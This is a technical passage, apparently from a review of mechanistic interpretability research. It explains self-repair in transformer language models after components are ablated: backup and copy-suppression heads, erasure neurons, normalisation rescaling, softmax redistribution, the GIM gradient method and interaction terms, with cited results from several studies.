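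The ten heads that contributed most to the correct name supplied 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another, so ablating the same number of heads in each would not have been a fair comparison. Gupta and colleagues zeroed whole heads and, where necessary, weakened one more, adjusting the ablations on one set of prompts until each removed roughly the same contribution. They then applied these ablations unchanged to 2,000 new prompts. The percentages in the last column follow from their figures.

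| Model | Contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

A negative drop means that the logit difference rose. The three smaller models overcorrected on average, so they favoured the right name slightly more after losing heads that had supported it. The three larger models repaired less than half of the loss. Repair generally declined with size, although the 1B model repaired more than the 410M model. Only one trained model of each size was tested, so the results can't show how much repair would vary between training runs.

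The percentage repaired also depends on the type of damage. Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the heads' weights to four bits, which weakens the heads without switching them off. Pythia-410M then repaired about 45% of the lost contribution and Pythia-12B about 9%. In a separate test of Pythia-410M using a deliberately poor version of the same method, ten heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, implying 68% repair. When they removed a random half of the eligible heads, repair varied around zero with no consistent trend across model sizes. Such a large ablation can remove the heads that would have made the repair.

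A model therefore has no single rate of repair. The Hydra experiment found about 70% repair in the middle layers of a seven-billion-parameter model, and Gupta and colleagues found 32% in a model of almost the same size. These results are compatible because the experiments used different methods. The Hydra experiment removed whole attention layers on factual prompts and measured a single token's logit, while Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads on prompts about names and measured the difference between two logits.

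### Repair that the formula misses

The formula compares the loss with the ablated component's direct effect, so it works best for components that write directly to the logits. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their study. Many heads, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, affect the logits mostly through later components.

Suppose a head affects the logit only through later components, and ablating it would lower the logit by 1.0 if no other head compensated. A backup takes over part of its work, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the model has repaired 70% of the damage. But the head's direct effect stays at zero, so the formula (change in logit minus change in direct effect) gives a self-repair of −0.3 − 0 = −0.3, which looks like breakage. Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. The formula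 would be a poor test of that impression, because both kinds of head often act through later components.

The same problem affects heads that influence the output both directly and through later components. For these heads the formula gives repair minus breakage, so a result near zero could mean that both occurred or neither did. Gupta and colleagues found signs of both in Pythia-2.8B. After the ablation, they held 19 of the responding heads at their outputs from the intact model so they could not compensate. The logit difference then fell by 1.316, compared with 0.476 when the heads were free to respond. The ablated heads had contributed only 0.888, so the ablation must have caused further damage that the responding heads were preventing or offsetting. The overall repair figure of 0.41 logits does not show most of this activity.

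Gong and colleagues turn this kind of freezing into a measure of repair. They ablate a set of heads S, then repeat the ablation while holding another head u at its original output. If m is the model's performance on the task,

repair by u = m(S ablated) − m(S ablated and u frozen)

A positive result means that the model does worse when u can't respond, so u's response was contributing to the repair. Because the calculation doesn't use the direct effect of the ablated heads, it can also detect repair of heads that act through other heads. Gong and colleagues applied it to S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads as well as name movers.

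Freezing and direct effects can give different estimates of repair, even for the same heads. After Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11. Freezing those eight heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.57. One possible reason is that later components cancel part of what the backups add. Freezing also requires the researcher to choose which heads to freeze. If several heads can do the same job, freezing one may have little effect because another compensates.

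The direct effect can also be a misleading starting point. It describes what a component's output would add to the logit if it reached the end of the model unchanged. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) gives an example from a four-layer transformer where later components remove much of what an early head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.9 in response, ablating the head lowers the logit by just 0.1. The formula then gives 0.9 of self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

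Ahmad and colleagues add that the direct effect becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output. They argue this is why every compensating component found in earlier studies was in a late layer. If they are right, self-repair may seem concentrated in later layers partly because that is where researchers could measure it.

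## Later components that take over or stop suppressing

Suppose a later component contributes 1 more to a token's logit after an ablation than it did before. A rise from 0 to 1 means the component has taken over some of the lost work, while a rise from −1 to 0 means it has only stopped suppressing the token. The self-repair formula gives 1 logit of repair in both cases, but they have different implications for how much the ablated component mattered.

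### A toy model of both responses

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that consists of one equation. An input u sets the value of a component x, so that x = u in the intact model. The output y is the sum of x and a later component f, which can respond to both x and u:

y = x + f(x, u)

They ablate x by setting it to zero, and ask which functions f would leave y unchanged. Two simple ones are

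- erasure: f(x, u) = −x
- self-repair: f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

With u = 2, the two functions give these values:

| Function and run | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, x ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total effect of x is zero with either function, because y doesn't change. Setting x to zero while holding f at its original value lowers y from 0 to −2 with erasure and from 2 to 0 with self-repair, so x has a direct effect of 2 with either function.

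With erasure, f already cancels x before the ablation, so x adds nothing to the output. The total effect of zero fairly describes x's contribution, and the direct effect overstates it. With self-repair, the 2 in the intact output comes from x, but the total effect doesn't show this. Because "self-repair" usually covers all measured compensation, "takeover" is a less ambiguous name for a function that replaces x.

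Erasure depends only on x, but a component that takes over after x is removed must get u another way. In the IOI task, a later head can easily do this by attending to "Mary", which is still in the prompt.

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, are a well-studied case of suppression. *Copy Suppression* examines what 10.7 (L10H7 in the paper's notation) does on ordinary web text and describes a mechanism with three steps:

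1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
2. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely.

The head's weights support the last two steps. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. To test the attention step, the researchers gave the head an artificial input representing the prediction of a single token. In 95.7% of cases, the head attended more strongly to that token than to any other. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so the head might have been matching similar vectors, but a comparison using input embeddings on both sides gave evidence against this.

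The mechanism also accounts for most of what the head does on real text. The researchers sampled from the 5% of completions where the head reduced the model's loss most, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities remained.

Copy suppression leads to repair because it depends on an earlier prediction. If an ablation removes the components that predict "love", the head attends less to "love" and suppresses it less. In the IOI task, the negative heads depend in the same way on the name movers' prediction of "Mary". To test this, the researchers replaced the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers with its value on ABC prompts. The heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a remaining difference of 0.08 for head 10.7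 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

### What supplies the other 61%

The two negative heads account for 39% of the repair, and all the other later components together account for a net 61%. Among these others, the backup heads stand out. They were not strongly suppressing "Mary" before the ablation, so their new support for it is a case of takeover.

When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. *Copy Suppression* tests this on 141 names by multiplying the weights that determine what a name mover writes by the weights that determine where a later head attends. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more.

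It is less clear which part of the name movers' output keeps the backup heads from taking over. Removing the part that raises the logit of "Mary" changed the contributions of most backup heads very little, so some other information in the same output must control them. Even head 10.7 relied slightly more on this other information than on the prediction itself when choosing between the names, so the three-step account is incomplete for the negative heads too. The researchers could not say what the other information represents.

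Gupta and colleagues find a related difference in Pythia models with a more selective intervention. They removed the name-retrieving heads' output from the input to selected later heads, but let every other component still receive it. The suppression heads then suppressed less. The backup heads' average contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, unlike their response to a full ablation. So in these models, losing the direct signal is not enough to make the backup heads take over, and their response seems to depend on wider changes in the computation. This is consistent with the result from GPT-2 small's weights, which shows that name movers can influence backup heads directly, but not that this influence accounts for the whole response.

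### How the balance varies between models

The 39% figure applies to one ablation in one small model. In GPT-2 XL, a much larger model in the same family, Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name. The model repaired 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from suppression heads and 0.51 from all the other heads and MLP layers. Most of the rest came from the final normalisation.

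Released suppression can't exceed the amount of suppression in the intact model. In intact GPT-2 XL, the suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41, so the ten-head ablation had already released most of that suppression. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much repair as the suppression heads.

They also divided up the repair in the six Pythia models whose overall repair rates differed so widely, using the same ablations.

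| Model | Two suppression heads | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Final normalisation | Total repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | 1.021 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | 0.783 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.412 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.268 |
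| Pythia-12B | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.270 |

Models with similar total self-repair can achieve it in different ways. Released suppression supplied about two thirds of the repair in Pythia-410M and almost none in Pythia-1.4B, although repair slightly exceeded the loss in both. In Pythia-1B, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive responses from attention heads outside the suppression group, while in Pythia-12B, 34 heads were needed to reach that share.

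Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models tend to overshoot. When they calculated the logit difference after each layer, it rose above its final value and then fell in the four smaller models, but peaked at the output in the two largest. Later components could be suppressing the excess, so smaller models would have more suppression to lose after an ablation. This fits Pythia-410M better than the 1B and 1.4B models, which also overshoot but got almost no repair from their two suppression heads. The overshoot also depends on the choice of score, since it disappears from the average when the correct name's logit is compared with the mean of all the other logits.

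The table shows which components changed, but it doesn't fully separate those that took over from those that stopped suppressing the answer. Gupta and colleagues chose the two heads in each model that scored highest on tests for copy suppression, so if a third head or an MLP layer also stopped suppressing the answer, its change appears in another column.

### Erasure in MLP layers

MLP layers can suppress a prediction too. In the Hydra experiment, some of the compensation came from later MLP layers that suppressed the most likely token less. McGrath and colleagues call this suppression "erasure" and suggest that it may help manage what stays in the residual stream. They warn that the neurons responsible may be hard to interpret from the text because they respond to what the model has already computed.

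Rushing and Nanda use the term anti-erasure for cases where a later component stops suppressing an earlier component's output once the earlier one is ablated. In their example, an early component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N responds by adding −0.7x. If zero-ablating P also reduces N's contribution to zero, the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the measured self-repair is 0.7x.

The example requires N to respond to P. Suppose instead that an earlier component independently causes P to add x and N to subtract 0.7x. Ablating P would then leave N's −0.7x in place, and the logit would fall by the full x. Rushing and Nanda don't count this as erasure, even though the contributions in the intact model are the same as in the example. So opposite signs in the intact model aren't enough to show that one component is erasing another's output.

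### Which neurons stop suppressing?

To study individual neurons, Rushing and Nanda ablated Pythia-160M's head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer. They selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most, then found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. Selecting neurons this way guaranteed that their contributions increased, but not where the increase started. On most tokens, the neuron's contribution was negative before the ablation and less negative afterwards. The MLP layer as a whole usually supported the correct token in the intact model, so the erasure by individual neurons was not visible in the layer's total.

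They then ablated one head in each of four models and measured repair by neurons in the final MLP layer, using the 2% of tokens on which the head had its highest direct effect. In Llama-7B, at least one neuron repaired 10% or more of the head's direct effect on over 40% of these tokens. If the layer's 11,008 neurons shared a complete repair equally, each would contribute less than 0.01%.

The top neuron in this result can differ from token to token. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each of the tokens where head 10.11 received the most repair. No neuron appeared in the top ten on more than 16% of those tokens. Anecdotally, the same neurons often helped at several positions in one prompt, but the neurons varied between prompts. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons may suppress different groups of related tokens. So a researcher who identifies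 the repairing neurons on one prompt can't assume that freezing them will prevent repair on another.

The few neurons that change a lot also account for only part of the response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer barely change, while the other 40% mostly make small changes in both directions that largely cancel. This cancellation can make a short list of neurons look more complete than it is. For example, if the top few neurons add 0.8 to the logit and hundreds of others together subtract 0.5, the net repair is 0.3, and the top few appear to explain more than 250% of it.

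Not all the top repairing neurons are erasure neurons. They typically had negative contributions in GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, but in Llama-7B only the top-ranked neuron had a negative contribution on average. The other leading neurons in Llama-7B may have contributed to repair by taking over or by increasing support they already gave, so how quickly a few neurons accumulate repair doesn't show which mechanism is responsible.

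### Opposition between layers in intact models

More recent evidence suggests that later layers often oppose earlier ones even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. Most of the opposition seemed to come from MLP layers.

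Patrawala and colleagues multiplied a layer's output by factors between zero and two to check that the next layer was responding to it. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the factor. When they removed the output completely, some layers, especially early ones, instead wrote in the same direction as the missing output. They caution that such an extreme change takes the model outside its normal range, and that a separate self-repair mechanism could be responsible.

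These results make it more plausible that much compensation starts as opposition in the intact model, but they don't show how much of self-repair starts this way. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, and most of each vector may have little to do with the correct token's logit. The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, whereas the erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda studied are in the last layer. The opposition is absent from GPT-2, which has both copy suppression heads and erasure neurons, so the mechanisms are not identical.

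### Using the sign to tell them apart

The simplest way to tell whether a later component takes over or stops suppressing is to measure its direct effect before and after the ablation and check whether it was negative before. In each of the invented cases below, the ablated component had supported the correct token, and the later component's direct effect rises by 0.6.

| Before | After | Interpretation |
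|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Takeover by a component that had contributed nothing |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Takeover by a component that was already helping |
| −0.6 | 0 | Released suppression |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 of released suppression and 0.2 of takeover |

The signs are reversed if the ablated component was itself suppressing the token. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 lowers a prediction that would otherwise cause head 11.10 to suppress the same token. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10's contribution more negative as it takes over the suppression.

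Whether a later component appears to take over or stop suppressing also depends on the unit of measurement. In Pythia-160M, the final MLP layer usually had a positive contribution even when its most important repairing neuron had a negative one. If that neuron stops suppressing the token, the layer's total becomes more positive, which looks like takeover by a component that was already promoting the token. Averaging over prompts can hide the sign in the same way, so the comparison should be made for each prompt and, where possible, each neuron.

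When the metric is a logit difference, the two logits also need checking separately, because a head can make a positive contribution while suppressing both names. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7's contribution became positive after they ablated the name movers, which could mean that it had begun to support "Mary". But the contribution would also be positive, at +0.2, if the head lowered the logit of "Mary" by 0.3 and that of "John" by 0.5.

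A component is harder to classify when its contribution to a single logit crosses zero. The last row of the table splits the change at zero for convenience, but this doesn't prove that two mechanisms are at work. Ahmad and colleagues argue that one fixed linear response can shift a component from opposing an answer to supporting it.

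## Repair by normalisation and softmax

Some compensation comes from normalisation and softmax rather than from later components. The repair of last-layer heads in Pythia-1B, for example, can only come from the final normalisation. If an ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the normalisation's divisor shrinks too, so whatever is left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Softmax has a similar effect inside an attention head. Its weights must sum to one, so when one position loses weight, the others gain it.

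### How a smaller divisor raises the logit

When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze every later component, letting only the normalisation factor change, the model still recovered a significant part of the lost logit. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. The models they studied use either LayerNorm, which divides by the standard deviation of the stream's entries, or the closely related RMSNorm, and the argument is the same for both.

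The effect is easiest to derive for a last-layer head in a Pythia model. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel there, so ablating the head changes nothing in the final residual stream except the head's own output. Let R be the final stream, w the direction for the correct token, and ΔH the change in the head's output. S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation (S is the σ of the earlier formula for the logit). Leaving out constant terms,

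original logit = R·w / S

new logit = (R + ΔH)·w / S′

The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor, is ΔDE = ΔH·w / S. Substituting this into the new logit and subtracting the original gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the divisor stays the same, S/S′ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly ΔDE. If the divisor shrinks, the ratio exceeds 1 and the normalisation amplifies the rest of the model's contribution to the logit.

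Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, and that ablating the head removes this whole effect and raises S/S′ to 1.02. The existing logit grows by 2%, or 0.20, and the loss of the head's contribution grows from 0.50 to 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The 2% change in the divisor has repaired 0.19 logits, or 38% of the head's direct effect.

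This percentage depends heavily on the size of the direct effect relative to the logit. With the same ratio and a direct effect of 2.0, the repair would be 0.16, or only 8% of the direct effect. Normalisation can therefore appear to repair a large share of a weakly contributing head's effect.

The amount of repair measured also depends on the metric. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it increases the difference between two logits in proportion to its size. In the TransformerLens example, "Mary" had a logit of 18.09 and led "John" by 2.74. Multiplying both logits by 1.02 would add 0.36 to the logit of "Mary" but only 0.05 to the logit difference. Rescaling also cannot restore information that only the ablated head supplied. If no other component distinguished the two names, the logit difference after the ablation would be zero, and rescaling would leave it at zero.

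### Why ablation shrinks the residual stream

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream shrinks because components tend to write in similar directions. If a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably support it too, so the head's output points partly the same way as the rest of the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream. A replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point in that direction, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

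As an invented example, suppose the rest of the stream has length 20, the head's output has length 2, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.2. The squared length of the whole stream is then 400 + 4 + 16 = 420. Zero ablation leaves 400, so the ratio of the original length to the ablated length is about 1.025. Resample ablation with a vector of length 2 perpendicular to the rest of the stream leaves 404, for a ratio of about 1.020. Zero ablation shrinks the stream more because it replaces the head's output with nothing.

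Measurements on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M follow the same order. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, the ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda chose the head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages may be lower for other heads. In GPT-2 small, they found that zero ablation changed the divisor much more than the other methods for one last-layer head, but that all three had similar effects for another.

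Zero ablation can even raise the correct token's logit when the head was supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda observed this with another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could have caused the repair. In the illustration above, removing the head's contribution lowers the logit to 9.5 before rescaling. A 5% smaller divisor brings it back to 10, and any further shrinkage raises it above its original value. A 5% reduction is realistic, since Rushing and Nanda report that ablating a single last-layer head can shrink the stream by about that much. A researcher who looked only at the change in the logit would conclude that the head had been hurting the prediction.

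### How much repair comes from normalisation?

Estimates of normalisation's share range from a few percent to about a third, but they are shares of different things.

| Study | Intervention | Quantity compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads | Repair by normalisation as a share of the head's direct effect | About 30% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Moving a neuron's signal towards its value on the opposite statement, or beyond it | Share of the change in a later neuron's contribution that rescaling could explain | At most 4.5% |
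| Gong and colleagues | Zero ablation of three name movers | Growth in the backup heads' importance that survives frozen normalisation | About 80% |

The 30% figure is an average of clipped percentages over each head's top 2% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda advise treating it as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement. On many tokens, normalisation repaired more than the head's entire direct effect, so the 30% average could also arise if normalisation fully replaced the head's contribution on about three tokens in ten and did nothing on the rest.

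Their discussion later describes the same figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model repairs 50% of a head's direct effect and normalisation repairs 30% of that effect, normalisation supplies 60% of the repair. Gupta and colleagues had earlier calculated shares of total repair in six Pythia models, and found that the final normalisation supplied between 3% and 18%. Those experiments measured a logit difference, which rescaling usually affects less than the correct token's logit.

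Ahmad and colleagues tested the narrower claim that a change in the normalisation divisor explains how later neurons' contributions change when one or two important neurons are disturbed. If only the divisor changed, each later contribution would be multiplied by the ratio of the old divisor to the new one. They compared this prediction with the observed changes for three neurons, one each from a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model. In half of the cases they tabulated, rescaling predicted a change in the wrong direction. In the others it explained at most 4.5% of the change, or at most 0.6% when the disturbance stayed within the range of naturally occurring values. The contributions of all three neurons also changed sign, from against the correct answer to in favour of it, which multiplying by a positive ratio can't do.

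The 4.5% would be small even if the divisor had changed as much as in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, because the ratio here multiplies one neuron's contribution rather than the whole logit. For example, on false statements in the Qwen model, replacing the important neurons' signals with their values on the opposite statement gave a ratio of 1.024. Multiplying the model's original margin of 11.86 between the two answers by that ratio adds about 0.28, while multiplying the later neuron's original contribution of −2.88 by it changes that contribution by only −0.07.

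The intervention also differs from an ordinary ablation because it exchanges a signal for its opposite instead of removing it. Exaggerating the exchange can make the stream longer. At the strongest setting, the ratio fell to 0.89 on true statements in the Qwen model, so normalisation was weakening the later neurons' contributions. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deleting a component usually shrinks the stream, and say their result does not carry over to such ablations.

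Gong and colleagues deleted the three name movers, then measured how much more the output changed when they ablated another head than when they ablated that head in the intact model. To rule out rescaling, they repeated the ablations with the normalisation divisors fixed at their original values. The documented backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had therefore made unrelated heads look slightly like backups, and removing it made the real backups easier to identify. The score squares the change in the output across the whole vocabulary and isn't measured in logits of the correct name, so the missing 20% doesn't show how much normalisation restores the correct name's logit.

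Together, the estimates indicate that normalisation does little to explain the responses of backup heads or of the later neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied, but that it causes substantial error when a researcher ablates a late head and tracks a single logit.

### Softmax redistribution inside a head

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another form of compensation that needs no backup component. An attention head scores each position it can read by comparing a query vector from the current position with that position's key vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the positions' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

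Suppose a text mentions "Paris" twice and a head attends equally to both mentions. Each mention has a value of 1, and a third, irrelevant position has a value of 0. Removing a score here means setting it so low that softmax gives the position no weight. The intact head's numbers come from Edin and colleagues' illustration.

| Scores removed | Weight on first "Paris" | Weight on second "Paris" | Weight on third position | Head's output |
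|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| First "Paris" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second "Paris" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either score alone has no effect because softmax transfers its weight to the other mention, which supplies the same information. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. If the researcher instead set one weight to zero after the softmax step, the other would stay at 0.5 and the output would fall to 0.5.

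The redistribution happens inside the head, so it doesn't affect an experiment that replaces the head's whole output. It matters when ablating earlier components that influence where the head attends. If an earlier component raises only the score of the first "Paris", ablating it moves the attention to the second and leaves the prediction unchanged. If that component also has no direct effect on the logit, the self-repair formula gives zero in this case.

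Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models among the most important 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and changing any of those weights would have had nearly the same effect on the output. Every input contained such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The totals also depend on the thresholds, which they set only to obtain cases they could count. In these cases, removing the two highest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The test confirms that redistribution hides the importance of the scores when its conditions hold, but it doesn't measure what share of a model's total self-repair comes from softmax.

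### Why gradients miss it too

A large model can have billions of connections between components, and ablating each one separately takes too long. Many circuit searches therefore use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all connections. Multiplying each gradient by the change an ablation would make to that value gives an estimate of the ablation's effect.

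Gradients inherit the problem because they also consider one small change at a time. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on position j, and gⱼ the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient for the corresponding score is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum covers the other positions. Raising one score increases that position's weight but takes weight from the rest. If the positions that lose weight are just as useful, the gain and the loss cancel. For the first "Paris", the formula gives 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0, even though the gradient for its weight is 1.

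Softmax weights are never exactly zero in practice, so the cancellation is rarely complete. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 on the same three positions, the gradient for either mention of "Paris" is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01, but removing both scores would lower the output by 0.98.

### A modified backward pass

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's ordinary forward pass alone and changes how the backward pass calculates gradients. It makes three changes:

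- **Softmax temperature.** GIM divides the attention scores by 2 before recalculating the weights that enter the gradient, which makes the weights more even.
- **LayerNorm freeze.** GIM treats each normalisation divisor as a constant, so the gradient no longer includes the rescaling that hides part of a component's contribution.
- **Gradient normalisation.** GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

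In the example with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the higher temperature changes the weights to about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. Ignoring a constant factor that depends only on the temperature, the gradient for each "Paris" score rises to about 0.042, roughly four times its previous value. The irrelevant position now has enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing. Raising the temperature is a practical way to approximate the joint effect of removing several scores at once. Edin and colleagues developed the method by trial and error and chose the temperature using one model and two datasets.

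Gradient normalisation corrects for an overestimate, not for a form of repair. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15. Setting the input to zero reduces their product from 180 to 0. The ordinary gradient counts the input's influence through both the query and the key, so it predicts a drop of 360. Halving the gradient gives the right answer here, but Edin and colleagues point out that it is less accurate when a component affects the query much more than the key.

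### How well does GIM work?

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. Its main score measures how much of the model's logit difference a circuit recovers, averaged over circuits of many sizes. Across 11 combinations of model and task, GIM averaged 2.13. The next best method with results for all 11 averaged 1.56, and a standard gradient method without GIM's modifications averaged 0.93.

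A score above 1 means the circuits favoured the correct answer more strongly than the full model did, because they left out connections that suppress that answer. The benchmark therefore rewards methods for finding connections that support the correct answer, which isn't the same as reproducing the model's behaviour. On a second score that penalises any departure from the full model, GIM did about as well as the best earlier gradient method. Edin and colleagues object that this score penalises methods for correctly identifying strong suppressing connections.

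GIM also did not score highest in every comparison. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, patching each connection separately scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24. Patching one connection at a time should be especially vulnerable to redistribution, but redistribution must have had little effect on its score there. On the same task in a Qwen model, patching each connection separately scored only 1.21, while GIM scored 2.02.

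Edin and colleagues removed the modifications one at a time to see which mattered, using a related test in which GIM ranks the tokens of an input by importance. The scores below, for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, measure how far the model's output falls when the researchers remove the highest-ranked tokens, so higher is better.

| Version | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
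|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Without LayerNorm freeze | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Without gradient normalisation | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The LayerNorm freeze and gradient normalisation usually made a large difference, while the softmax temperature made little. Across all six datasets, removing the temperature change never altered this score by more than 0.13, and sometimes improved it. The temperature change mattered more on a companion test that removes the least important tokens first, especially for Qwen-2.5 3B. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over to circuit finding because it relies on the same gradients, but they didn't repeat the removal test for that use. GIM's benchmark results are therefore better evidence for correcting gradients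 in general than for the importance of softmax redistribution.

A joint effect is not always the right thing to estimate. If an ablation would lower only the score of the first "Paris", the prediction would survive, and a near-zero estimate is correct. If it would lower both scores, perhaps by changing the query that the head compares with every key, the joint effect is the relevant one. GIM assumes that all interacting scores change together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and leave open how to tell which scores a given ablation would change.

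## Finding backups that single ablations hide

In the earlier example with two heads, B adds nothing while A works but adds 1.6 once A is ablated, so measuring B more carefully in the intact model wouldn't reveal that it is a backup. A researcher who suspects that A has a backup has to ablate A first and then test the other heads again.

### Two components with identical records

The proof by Gong and colleagues that an intact model can hide a backup uses a very small example. Let q be 1 while the primary component works and 0 once it is ablated. A backup and an irrelevant component have activations b and n, both equal to 1 in the intact model, and the correct answer's logit is

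logit = base + q + (1 − q) × b

The irrelevant component's n does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so b has no influence either. Ablating the backup or the irrelevant component therefore changes nothing, and the gradient of the logit is zero for both. Once q is 0, the backup supplies everything the primary component used to supply, so ablating the backup lowers the logit by 1. Ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

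The proof covers scores computed from one component at a time. It doesn't rule out finding a backup in the intact model by comparing it with the primary component, or by knowing what kind of input the backup would attend to.

### Interaction terms

Let δ(M) be the amount by which performance falls when a researcher ablates the set of components M. The interaction between components a and b is their joint effect minus their two single effects:

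I(a, b) = δ(a, b) − δ(a) − δ(b)

For heads A and B, this is the 1.6 calculated earlier. A positive interaction means the two components compensate for each other. A negative interaction means ablating either one already does some of the damage that ablating the other would do, as when both are steps in one chain. If the interaction is zero, the effects add up.

For three components, the interaction is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the pairwise interactions:

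I(a, b, c) = δ(a, b, c) − δ(a, b) − δ(a, c) − δ(b, c) + δ(a) + δ(b) + δ(c)

Suppose that three heads can each produce the answer alone. Ablating any one or two of them causes no drop in performance, and ablating all three causes a drop of 1. Every pairwise interaction is then zero and the three-way interaction is 1, so testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would not reveal this redundancy. Testing every set of three would mean testing 487,344 sets.

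Interactions between components also affect experiments that change only one. Researchers often use activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run, to estimate how much of an effect passes through that component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this estimate also includes interaction terms, which reflect how much the component's effect depends on the state of the others. They prove that these terms grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. The terms are negligible if the model's response between the two is nearly linear.

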